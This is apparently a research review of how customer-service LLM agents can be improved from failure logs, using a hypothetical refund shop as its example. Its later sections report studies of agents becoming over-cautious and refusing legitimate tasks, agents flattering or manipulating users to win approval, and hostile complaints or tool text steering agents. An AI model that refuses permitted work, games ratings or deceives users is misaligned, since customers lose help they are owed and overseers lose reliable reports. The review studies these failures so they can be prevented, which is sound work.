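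p = 2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

A useless change would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in seven. With 13 repairs and 4 regressions, p would be 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the verdict can depend on a single task. (ROAD's drop after its second round could be noise for the same reason.)

Pairing still saves many runs. If a change fixes 12% of tasks and breaks 7%, for a net gain of 5 points, the team needs about 600 tasks to detect it, each run once under both versions, instead of 1,250 runs per version on separate samples.

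### Self-Harness

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, build a check for regressions into the optimiser itself. A model improves its own harness in rounds:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and a verifier marks each run as a pass or a fail.
2. Each failed run gets a signature with three parts: what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Runs belong to the same group only if all three parts match.
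3. The model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. It sees the groups, the results of earlier edits and examples of successful behaviour that it should preserve.
4. Every edited harness runs on the original tasks and on a held-out set that the model never sees. Self-Harness keeps an edit only if neither set gets worse and at least one improves. It then merges the edits it has kept.

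The signatures separate failures that produce the same verifier result. Two runs may both time out but need different fixes, because one agent repeated a broken command and the other never stopped exploring. In one failure of the second kind, an agent counting the tokens in a data set kept searching after it had found the relevant information, and ran out of time without writing an answer. Self-Harness added an instruction to create the required file as early as possible.

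The team tested the method on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | Original tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

These gains are large, but the held-out percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted twice each, which would mean nine, six and six extra successes out of 42 attempts. Scores on the held-out tasks also determine which edits are kept, so these tasks act as a validation set and the scores are probably too high. Two of the three models gained more on the held-out tasks than on the tasks that inspired the edits, possibly because the rule kept some edits that scored well by luck. A third set of tasks, unused until the end, would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

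The shop could borrow the signatures and the small edits. It couldn't use the acceptance rule if it had only failures, because the rule also needs tasks the agent already passes and a verifier for every new run.

### Evaluation noise in memory systems

Fang and colleagues measured how often optimisers treat noise as improvement. They studied memory systems, which extract and store facts from past conversations, then retrieve them when an agent has to answer a question. They tracked four methods that improve such systems automatically, including MemPro and GEPA, on three sets of questions with known answers.

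On one benchmark, LoCoMo, the team scored each method's chosen version three more times. Between 50% and 96% of the edits the methods had accepted fell within the noise, meaning they changed the score by less than twice the standard deviation of the differences between repeated scores. Some of those edits may have helped, but scoring each version once can't show whether they did. Most of the noise came from the model writing different answers, not from the grading. In MemPro, regrading the same answers changed 0.4% of the verdicts, while generating new answers changed 7.5%.

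The failures were also a poor guide to what needed fixing. The team reran each of MemPro's initial failures, then gave the model the passages that contained the answer. Depending on the benchmark, they could trace only 26–40% of the failures to a stage of the memory system, such as extraction or retrieval. On LoCoMo, 31% of the failures disappeared on the rerun, and 34% remained even when the model had the right passages. An optimiser that treats every failure as a flaw in the memory system will therefore mostly work on the wrong problems.

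Good diagnosis helped with repairs. In two of the methods, 17 of the 28 edits aimed at the stage with the most traceable failures raised the score, compared with 1 of the 42 other edits. But the well-aimed edits broke as many correct answers as the others did, about 4–6%. Each edit changed something that every question used, such as the retrieval settings or the answer prompt. The shop has the same problem, because its agent reads a new refund rule even when a customer only wants to change an address.

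Fang and colleagues describe the result of an edit with this approximation:

change in accuracy ≈ (1 − p) × φ × r − p × h + noise

Here p is the accuracy before the edit, φ is the share of failures due to the cause the edit targets, r is the share of those failures it repairs, and h is the share of correct answers it breaks. Suppose the shop's agent answers 70% of requests correctly and half of its failures have one cause. An edit that repairs 40% of those failures and breaks 5% of the correct answers gains 6 points and loses 3.5, so accuracy rises to 72.5%. If the next edit has the same r and h but targets a cause behind only a fifth of the remaining failures, it gains 2.2 points and loses 3.6, so accuracy falls.

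The team compared the first and second halves of the runs in 18 combinations of method and benchmark. Repairs per edit were lower in the second half in all 18, while regressions usually fell less or not at all. In 16 of the 18, late edits broke at least as many answers as they repaired. Many of the late repairs weren't real. When the team scored MemPro's versions from before and after each edit three times each, only 4 of the 98 recorded repairs were answers that went from wrong every time to right every time.

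The team then added three remedies to MemPro:

- Verified feedback: score each version twice and retry its failures, then tell the optimiser which failures keep coming back.
- Repair rounds: show a separate session which questions an edit repaired and which it broke, and ask it to narrow the edit.
- Paired acceptance: keep an edit only if its repairs outnumber its regressions, counting only changes that hold up in both scorings.

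Verified feedback raised the share of the optimiser's targets that were persistent failures from 69% to at least 90%. Repair rounds cut the lasting regressions per edit from 2.5 to 1.4. With all three remedies, accuracy on the 154 questions that guided the edits rose from 76% to 92%. On new questions the gain over the starting system was only about 3 to 5 points, and unmodified MemPro gained nearly as much:

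| Version of MemPro | Gain on new questions, first experiment | Gain in a second experiment with a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.8 ± 2.0 points | 3.2 ± 1.4 points |
| Unmodified, each version scored twice | not tested | 2.6 ± 2.1 points |
| All three remedies | 3.5 ± 0.3 points | 4.8 ± 0.8 points |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across optimisation runs. The differences in average gain aren't statistically significant, so this study doesn't show that the remedies produce better systems. They do seem to make the result more predictable, which matters to a team that will probably run its optimiser only once. Scoring each version twice without the other changes didn't make the result more predictable.

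### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Most optimisers keep a change if the score goes up. If a useless change flips the results of ten tasks, and each is equally likely to flip from fail to pass or from pass to fail, the score will rise 38% of the time. An optimiser that tries ten such changes will therefore keep about four of them. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one data set and reports whichever look significant.

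PACE runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps a running measure of the evidence that the new version is better. The measure starts at 1, and each repair multiplies it by 1.5 and each regression by 0.5. PACE accepts the change if the measure reaches 20, so eight repairs with no regressions are enough. After the shop's 12 repairs and 5 regressions, the measure would be only about 4, so PACE would keep testing unless the measure had already reached 20 along the way. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks. But this limit applies to each change separately, so a team that tries 20 useless changes could still accept one on average.

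ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models solving school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. The usual rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them didn't help on a separate set of problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. However, when the harmful instruction was milder, PACE's stricter rule gained 14 points, while the usual rule gained 18. The experiments cover only prompt edits and models far weaker than those the shop would use.

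Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, go further and look for situations in which a new lesson does harm. Their method, falsification-gated self-evolution, writes each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The agent tries the lesson temporarily on three kinds of task:

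- 8 tasks that the lesson should improve
- 16 tasks designed to expose a lesson that is too broad
- 16 tasks that the agent already solves

For the lesson "refund to the payment method on the order", the second group could include a customer who paid partly with a gift card, or one who asks for a gift card refund that the policy allows. By default, the agent keeps a lesson only if it raises the score on the first group by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, the method narrows the conditions for using it and tests it again.

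In one run, the method kept 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the first group but failed on 23% of the tasks designed to expose them. Without those tasks, the share of harmful lessons it kept rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the verifiers with an LLM judge lowered the success rate on τ-bench retail tasks from 72.4% to 68.1%.

These tests are small. One failure out of 16 is more than 5%, so a lesson has to pass all 16 tasks in the second group. A lesson with a true failure rate of 17% on such tasks would still pass all 16 about one time in 20. The method also needs verifiers and an archive of successes, so a shop with only failures couldn't run it as described. The shop could instead ask a language model to invent requests for which a new rule would be wrong, then have staff check how the agent handles them.

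### Repeating the whole optimisation

Testing one optimised agent many times shows how good that agent is, but not whether the optimiser would do as well if run again. Park and colleagues therefore ran AutoSaddler twice on the assistant tasks of GAIA-2, with separate training, validation and test sets, each built around different simulated people. On 112 test tasks, the original agent scored 51.5%, and the two optimised agents scored 60.7% and 58.6%. Two runs are too few to measure the variation between runs well, but they make it less likely that the first result was luck. GEPA and Meta-Harness were also run twice each, and their agents scored between 47.9% and 51.5%, so neither optimiser improved on the original agent.

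AutoSaddler depended heavily on its validation set. Without it, the score fell to 50.0%, slightly below the original agent's. Singh and colleagues' coding agent worked without a validation set, but it rewrote the prompt only once. AutoSaddler makes dozens of edits, so it has many more chances to keep a harmful one.

Edits to code and tools broke 8% of the tasks that had passed, compared with 17% for edits to wording, and fixed a similar share of the failures in each training batch (55% versus 58%). This supports putting rules into code when a program can check them, as with the shop's refund tool.

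### Extra attempts at the same cost

Automatic optimisation uses many runs, and a team could spend those runs on extra attempts at each task instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compare the two on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method got five attempts per task, and the scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

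| Use of the attempts | Without tests | With tests to pick a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeatedly revising one attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Adapting the harness to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared harness did worse than trying again, with or without tests. The team also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34, where the average score stayed at 63.2%. This test is stricter than the one in *Self-Harness*, which used its held-out tasks to help choose the edits.

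AutoSaddler had a more favourable result, raising the score from 40% to 50% on 40 unused tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, though that is a gain of only four tasks. The two studies used different optimisers and starting harnesses, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models were already close to their limits on these tasks, and that a simple harness was enough for most of the tasks the models could solve.

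Adapting the harness clearly helped in long, unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of each game by playing it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with an adapted harness and 43.3 with repeated attempts using a fixed one. But the agent built a separate harness for each game while playing it, so this result doesn't show that improving a harness on old tasks helps on new ones.

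Lee and colleagues cite this comparison to argue that harness optimisation is worthwhile only if the search is cheap. For the shop, its value also depends on how many requests will use the result. Making five attempts at each of 10,000 monthly requests would take 40,000 extra runs every month, whereas the shop pays to optimise a prompt only once. The extra attempts would also have to be drafts that stop before the agent changes anything. A better prompt is therefore attractive if it works on new requests, but the shop should also test the cheaper alternative of a few draft attempts.

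### Building a test set from failures

A team without a gold-standard set can build a useful test from its own log:

1. Turn each confirmed failure into a test that the team can run on any version.
2. Add a random sample of ordinary requests, including ones that the agent handled well.
3. Label a small set by hand, with two people checking the difficult cases. Use part of it to choose between versions and leave the rest untouched until the end.
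4. Run the old version several times on every task to find out which results change by themselves. Then run the new version equally often.
5. Count repairs and regressions separately for the old failures and the ordinary requests.
6. Release the new version gradually and keep a way back.

The test for the kettle conversation would start from a copy of the database in which the customer paid with PayPal and her second order hasn't shipped. A simulated customer would make the same requests. As in τ-bench, the test would check the final database, and the agent would pass only if the refund went to PayPal, the unshipped order had the new address and her default address stayed the same. Some of these tests will probably keep failing for a long time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveSaddler* that when an optimiser worked through its tasks in a fixed order, many failures from training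 remained in the final agent.

The ordinary requests are there to catch regressions. If a change breaks 5% of the requests that the agent used to handle well, a sample of 60 such requests has a 95% chance of including at least one broken request. *AgentDevel* (2026) recommends treating each switch from pass to fail as a serious risk, regardless of the average score. For the shop, a repeatable regression that sends money to the wrong account should block a release even if the total score rises.

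The team shouldn't add the two groups' results together, because old failures are much more common in the test set than in real traffic. Suppose the set has 40 old failures and 60 requests that the agent used to handle correctly. A new version repairs 20 of the failures and breaks 6 of the others, a net gain of 14 requests out of 100. But the shop's agent fails on only 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests. At the same rates, the new version would repair 500 of those failures and break 900 of the 9,000 successes, so monthly failures would rise from 1,000 to 1,400.

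The untouched labels can give an unbiased estimate only once. If the team changes the agent again after seeing the result, those tasks become part of the validation set, and the next estimate needs new labelled tasks.

Even a good test set leaves out some of what real customers do, so the shop can start the release with a trial in which the new version proposes actions without carrying them out. Staff compare its proposals with what the old version did. The shop can then give the new version a random 5% of requests, or about 500 a month, and review random samples from both versions. Only large problems will show up quickly. Even if staff could tell exactly which runs failed, a month at 5% would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 14%. Detecting smaller changes requires a larger share of requests or more time.

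Before the release, the shop should decide which results would make it switch back, and save the old model version, prompt, tools and settings together. Switching back stops new mistakes but doesn't return money the agent has already sent to the wrong account, so the shop should also limit the size of refunds a new version can issue without approval.

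## How an agent can get worse when errors are its only signal

A release test compares one version of an agent with the version before it. An agent that keeps learning from its mistakes may go through dozens of updates, and harm too small to make it fail any one test can add up. The shop's agent could pass every release test for a year and, by the end, be turning away customers it used to help.

Few studies follow an agent through many updates based only on failures. Most of the evidence comes from agents that also learn from successes, ratings or refusals, so it applies to failure-only learning by analogy.

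### Why caution looks free

Suppose a failed request costs the shop $40 on average and a transfer to a human costs $5. A transfer is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of failing is above 5/40, or 12.5%. But if the shop records only harmful actions, needless transfers never enter the pool, and an optimiser will treat them as free. Here is what could happen to 10,000 requests if the agent transfers the riskiest ones first:

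| Requests transferred | Failures | Cost of failures | Cost of transfers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 3,000 | 400 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $31,000 |
| 6,000 | 100 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| All | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The shop does best with 3,000 transfers, but an optimiser that sees only failures would prefer to transfer everyone. Counting every transfer as a failure doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still refuse refunds or keep asking customers to confirm. (ROAD's rule that customers must type a literal "YES" has a hidden cost of this kind.)

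### Evidence of over-caution

Agents do become more cautious when their context contains examples of caution, though some models barely change. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers put earlier refusals into an agent's context, then gave it legitimate tasks. These are the shares of legitimate tasks that the agent refused:

| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 refusals | 20 refusals |
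|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in agents that build up memories. When the memories included refusals of harmful tasks, the agents did fewer harmful things but also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

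Memories of harmless tasks alone had the opposite effect, making all seven models in the study more likely to carry out harmful requests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, the share that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. It was 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories, so the content of the memories mattered more than their length. Agents seem to pick up a general tendency to act or to decline from what their memories describe. A memory built only from failures will mostly describe things to avoid, so it could push an agent towards declining. This is an inference, because the refusals in this study were correct responses to harmful requests, not lessons from failed tasks.

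*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives a more direct example. A phone-support agent had a stored rule to stop asking a customer to find a setting after three failed attempts, and then escalate or try something else. The agent told a customer to look for "run_speed_test", the internal name of a diagnostic that wasn't in any menu. After at least eight failed attempts, the agent followed its rule and transferred the customer without having tried airplane mode, the network mode or mobile data, and the task failed. The rule is sensible, but it didn't cover confusion the agent caused itself. The researchers didn't rerun the conversation without the rule, so they don't know whether the agent would have succeeded.

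Caution can also lead to endless checking. *Sentry* (2026) describes a shopping agent with three recovery rules that ACE, the playbook method, had learned from earlier tasks. The agent found a product that matched the request, then kept comparing alternatives and never acted. *Sentry* proposes showing recovery advice only when the system has diagnosed a problem during the run. The shop could do this with a rule such as "search again using the customer's email", which is useful only after a search by order number has failed.

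Permission to stop doesn't always make an agent much less helpful. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), telling agents they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But this was a single fixed instruction, whereas the shop risks accumulating reasons to stop because failures only ever add them.

### How to notice and limit over-caution

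The shop can count transfers, refusals and requests for confirmation per 100 conversations, and compare each rate with the rate before the last update. A program can also easily find some needless questions, such as asking for an order number that the customer has already given. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists asking for information already in the context among the failure patterns in its 25 case studies. The random sample of ordinary requests in the shop's regression tests will also show whether customers still get refunds they are owed.

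Telling the agent what its mistakes and transfers cost can help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ greatly in how sure they need to be before they act without help. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points. Stating the costs and letting the model reason at length brought its decisions close to the best possible. The tests used yes-or-no predictions, which are simpler than refund conversations, so the shop should measure its own agent's transfers, and again whenever it changes the model.

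Training an agent's weights can make it too cautious about requests that only resemble those in the training data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained small models to refuse harmful requests. Two of the models then resisted more than 90% of such requests, but their refusal rate for harmless requests that looked harmful rose above 20%. Training a model to refuse one request makes it more likely to refuse any request that it represents in a similar way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reduces this effect by adding harmless examples to the training data. Building these from the innocent parts of the harmful requests worked better than using generic ones. If the shop trains its agent to refuse certain refunds, it should include examples of permitted refunds that customers request in similar words.

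### When the important cases are rare

An optimiser can also swing between too much caution and too little, especially when one kind of case is rare. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their system, Pythia, revises a prompt that a language model uses to decide whether a clinical note mentions a symptom. When the prompt misses too many cases, Pythia reads the misses and broadens it. When the prompt raises too many false alarms, Pythia reads those and narrows it. Pythia uses clinicians' labels, but each revision responds to only one kind of error, much as it would if the optimiser were given only harmful actions.

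The team used 200 notes to develop the prompts and another 200 to validate them. Performance on the validation notes was worse after seven iterations than after one:

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first iteration | F1, seventh iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog from Long COVID | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For brain fog, the share of cases that the prompt found swung between 0% and 100%. In two iterations it found none, yet its accuracy was 95–97% because nearly all the notes were negative. The shop could miss the same kind of failure by looking only at accuracy. If 3% of its customers qualify for an exception to the refund policy, an agent that never grants one will be right about 97% of the time.

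The validation notes include only about six brain fog cases, so a single case moves the detection rate by roughly 17 points, and chance probably explains some of the swings. Cagan and colleagues say the damage was worse for rarer symptoms, but shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost more than chest pain did.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first added an agent that told Pythia to try another direction whenever the results failed to improve. On brain fog, this produced the best F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but an F1 of zero on the validation notes. The second let all seven iterations finish, then chose the one with the best development score. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's summary for general readers, recommends the second remedy.

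The first iteration had the best development score for all three symptoms, so the successful remedy worked by discarding every later revision. This also discarded a better brain fog prompt from the second iteration, which had a validation F1 of 0.44. The shop should save every version so it can return to an early one, but it will need some labelled cases of both kinds to know which version to restore.

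### Rules that pile up

A failure can show that an agent needs a new rule, but it rarely shows that an old rule has become unnecessary. Suppose the shop's payment provider has a fault, and the agent learns to wait a day before issuing certain refunds. When the provider fixes the fault, the rule stays. Customers now wait for no reason, but no refund fails, so nothing in the pool shows that the rule is unnecessary.

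The best evidence that accumulated experience can harm an agent comes from *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Hippo* tested GPT-5.6 Sol with different kinds of memory on a sequence of 450 programming tasks, and at intervals retested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 new ones. Two existing methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (which stores reusable procedures), only added to their memories. Both helped at first, but the agent later did worse with either method than with no memory, on both sets of tasks.

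After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries, Agent Workflow Memory held 270, and Hippo, the team's own method, held 83. With Hippo, the agent solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than with either of the others. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because the test sets are small and the agent saw the tasks in only one order. These memories included lessons from successes as well as failures.

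Hippo adds lessons more selectively:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times.
2. A judge picks out attempts that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons.
3. A language model compares the eight attempts and writes one lesson, including the conditions under which it applies.
4. The model compares this lesson with similar ones in memory. It discards duplicates and replaces outdated or conflicting lessons.

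In one task, the agent had to create a project on a code-hosting site and add two members. It failed seven of eight attempts, partly because it mistook a documentation link called "Invite team members" for the real control. Hippo turned this into a lesson on how to add members and confirm that they appear in the list. On each of four similar tasks, an agent without memory failed all eight attempts, and an agent with the lesson succeeded in all eight.

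Song and colleagues also compared several ways of updating the memory on WebArena's simulated websites:

| How the memory changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Add a separate summary of each attempt | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, then only add lessons | 70.1% |
| Compare attempts, then add and delete lessons | 72.9% |
| Compare attempts, then also rewrite existing lessons | 54.6% |

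Writing better lessons helped more here than deleting old ones. Deletion mattered more in the long programming sequence, where a version of Hippo that only added lessons was 14 to 16 points behind the full version after 400 tasks. Freely rewriting old lessons gave worse results than having no memory, so a shop that wants to tidy its rules should replace or delete individual rules and leave the rest unchanged.

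One of Hippo's results suggests that a team with only failures can expect smaller gains. When most attempts at a task had succeeded, the lessons drawn from them raised success rates by an average of 23 points. The gain was 13 points when most had failed and 3.3 when all had failed. Tasks the agent never solves are probably harder to improve anyway, so the lack of successes may not explain the whole difference.

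### Why more lessons may not help

Adding a lesson also doesn't guarantee that the mistake will stop. In a run of 500 tasks, *DeepEdu-F* (2026) recorded 142 failures, and 81% of them resembled a later failure even though the system kept learning in between. The study had no comparison run without the lessons, so this figure doesn't show how many failures they prevented. But when a mistake keeps returning after a rule has been added for it, that is a clear sign that another rule won't be enough.

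Pasting old failures into the prompt can itself make an agent less successful. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied household tasks in ALFWorld. A small Qwen model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of it. Most of that gap could reflect harder situations, so the team also inserted failed actions without changing the simulated house, and compared their effect with that of neutral text of the same length. The failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did. The experiment tested only failures within a single run, but it is still a good reason to store a short lesson instead of a long transcript.

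The shop can watch for a rulebook that grows without improving the audited failure rate, as happened with the much longer playbook in Hu's thesis. Each rule should have a reason, a condition and a review date. At the review, staff can run the tests with the rule switched off and delete it if nothing gets worse.

Some rules need only a narrower condition. Tang and colleagues describe a rule that told an agent to edit an existing calendar event instead of creating a new one. The rule also applied when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. Narrowing it once removed all the failures on the tasks designed to expose this problem and kept 73% of the rule's benefit.

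### Errors that survive the deletion of a rule

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. Suppose the shop's agent has a rule that anyone who mentions a new address wants a new default address. The agent follows the rule in hundreds of conversations, and few customers notice. Someone then deletes the rule, but the conversations remain in the log. A model that later extracts rules from the log could treat those address changes as normal and write the same rule again.

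Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past runs and their outcomes but no written rules. For each new task, the agent looks up similar runs and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance, which it throws away afterwards. The team compared this with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks:

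| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Storing guidance cancelled the benefit of memory for the Llama model, while the Qwen model did much better with memory than without it, whether or not it stored guidance. The experiment measured the harm from storing guidance but didn't establish that error reproduction caused it. Wang and colleagues found only an association between suspect old rules and suspect new ones, and they identified suspect rules by their association with later results. Anti-Persistence also learns from both successes and failures. When the team restricted the Qwen model to one kind of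 guidance, the best kind on each benchmark came from successful runs.

The shop probably needs written rules, because staff have to read and approve them. It can record which rules were in the prompt during each run. When it deletes a rule, it can leave out the runs that had that rule in the prompt when it looks for new lessons, or at least have someone check them first.

### Fewer complaints without fewer errors

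If the shop judges its agent by how many complaints it gets, the agent can improve its score by pleasing customers or by making mistakes harder to notice. An agent that says refunds take up to eight weeks will get fewer complaints about missing refunds this month. Many failures already draw no complaints, so even a small change in wording could hide more of them.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Agent May Misevolve* how an agent can learn to please people at its owner's expense. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw past actions and their ratings, then handled a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often copied whatever had earned good ratings. A customer service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for, and a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of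 the models behaved this way without seeing the past actions and ratings.

The researchers designed those memories to be misleading, so the cases show that the problem can happen but not how often. They also let one service agent build up its own memories over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth, then suddenly became much worse, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The result suggests that a single incident can do lasting damage, although each checkpoint had only ten test requests.

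Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. A simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient answers, and each exchange went into the agent's memory. Averaging the models' scores over both kinds of task gives these rates of unsafe behaviour:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
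| Without biased feedback | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| With biased feedback | 75% | 85% | 88% |

(The paper's text gives 71.6% for the first round with feedback, but its detailed scores average 75%.) The increase over the three rounds overstates the effect of feedback. On tasks that required tools, two models became less safe from round to round even with no memory, so the later requests were probably harder. The eight-point gap in the third round is a better measure of that effect.

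Training a model's weights on user ratings can also make it worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update days after releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users.

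All these systems learned at least partly from approval, while the shop's optimiser would learn from complaints. Both signals depend on what the customer notices and likes, so similar problems seem likely, but these studies don't test an agent that learns only to avoid complaints.

A warning sign for the shop is that complaints fall more than the failure rate in its random audits. Higher refund spending or more repeat contacts would also be warning signs. The most useful countermeasure is to judge the agent by what happened to the order and the money, regardless of what the customer said.

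A reminder in the prompt helps somewhat. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, which lowered the rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Outside supervision may help more, though the results vary. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the Anchor method for testing lessons), a separate language model comments on each stage while a model trains itself on coding or mathematics. One Qwen model resisted tempting shortcuts in 61% of tests before self-training, 34% after ordinary self-training and 73% after supervised self-training. Across six models, supervision improved this score by 0 to 39 points. Comments based on the results of running the code helped most. This training relied on a program that checked the answers, and the shop has no such program.

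### False and hostile reports

A complaint can also be false. A customer might insist that the policy allows refunds to any card, either by mistake or to get money sent to the wrong account. If the agent correctly refuses, the complaint may still put the conversation in the failure pool. If the diagnosing model then treats the claim as true, its diagnosis will be that the agent should have agreed, and the optimiser may turn this into a rule that applies to every customer.

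Repeated claims are especially dangerous because repetition is usually a reason to make a rule more general. Ten complaints from one person using ten accounts can look like ten independent failures. Bad information can also come from a tool, for instance when the agent mistakes text in a search result for an instruction.

Misleading entries can be hard to spot because, like many in *MemEvoBench*, they contain accurate information but omit an important condition. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool to correct their own memories before answering, plus web search for questions that asked for advice. With biased feedback, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's third-round rate of unsafe answers to those questions from 80% to 30%. On tasks that required tools, where it had no web search, the rate fell only from 86% to 75%.

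Anyone's complaint can start an investigation, but the shop should determine the correct outcome only from the written policy, the order record or staff. For each rule, the shop should record the conversations behind it, the detector that flagged them, the model that wrote the rule and the person who approved it. If a group of complaints turns out to be fraudulent, staff can then find every rule based on them.

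A person should approve any rule that changes what the agent is allowed to do, such as who it can send money to, which identity checks it can skip or whose data it can show. A rule that only tells the agent to read the order before replying is much less risky, and the shop could accept it if it passes the usual regression tests.

### Making updates reversible

Updates should be small and separate, so that staff can remove one without losing the others. Removing an update is much easier when it is a rule in a list than when it is a change to trained weights.

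The copy the shop saves before each update should include the agent's memory. If the shop restores only the old prompt, the agent may still retrieve lessons it stored under the bad one. The shop should also mark the conversations from the bad period, so that the next round of learning doesn't treat them as examples of normal behaviour. Because one highly rated refund may be enough to change an agent's behaviour, saving a copy only once a month could force the shop to choose between keeping the damage and losing weeks of useful lessons.
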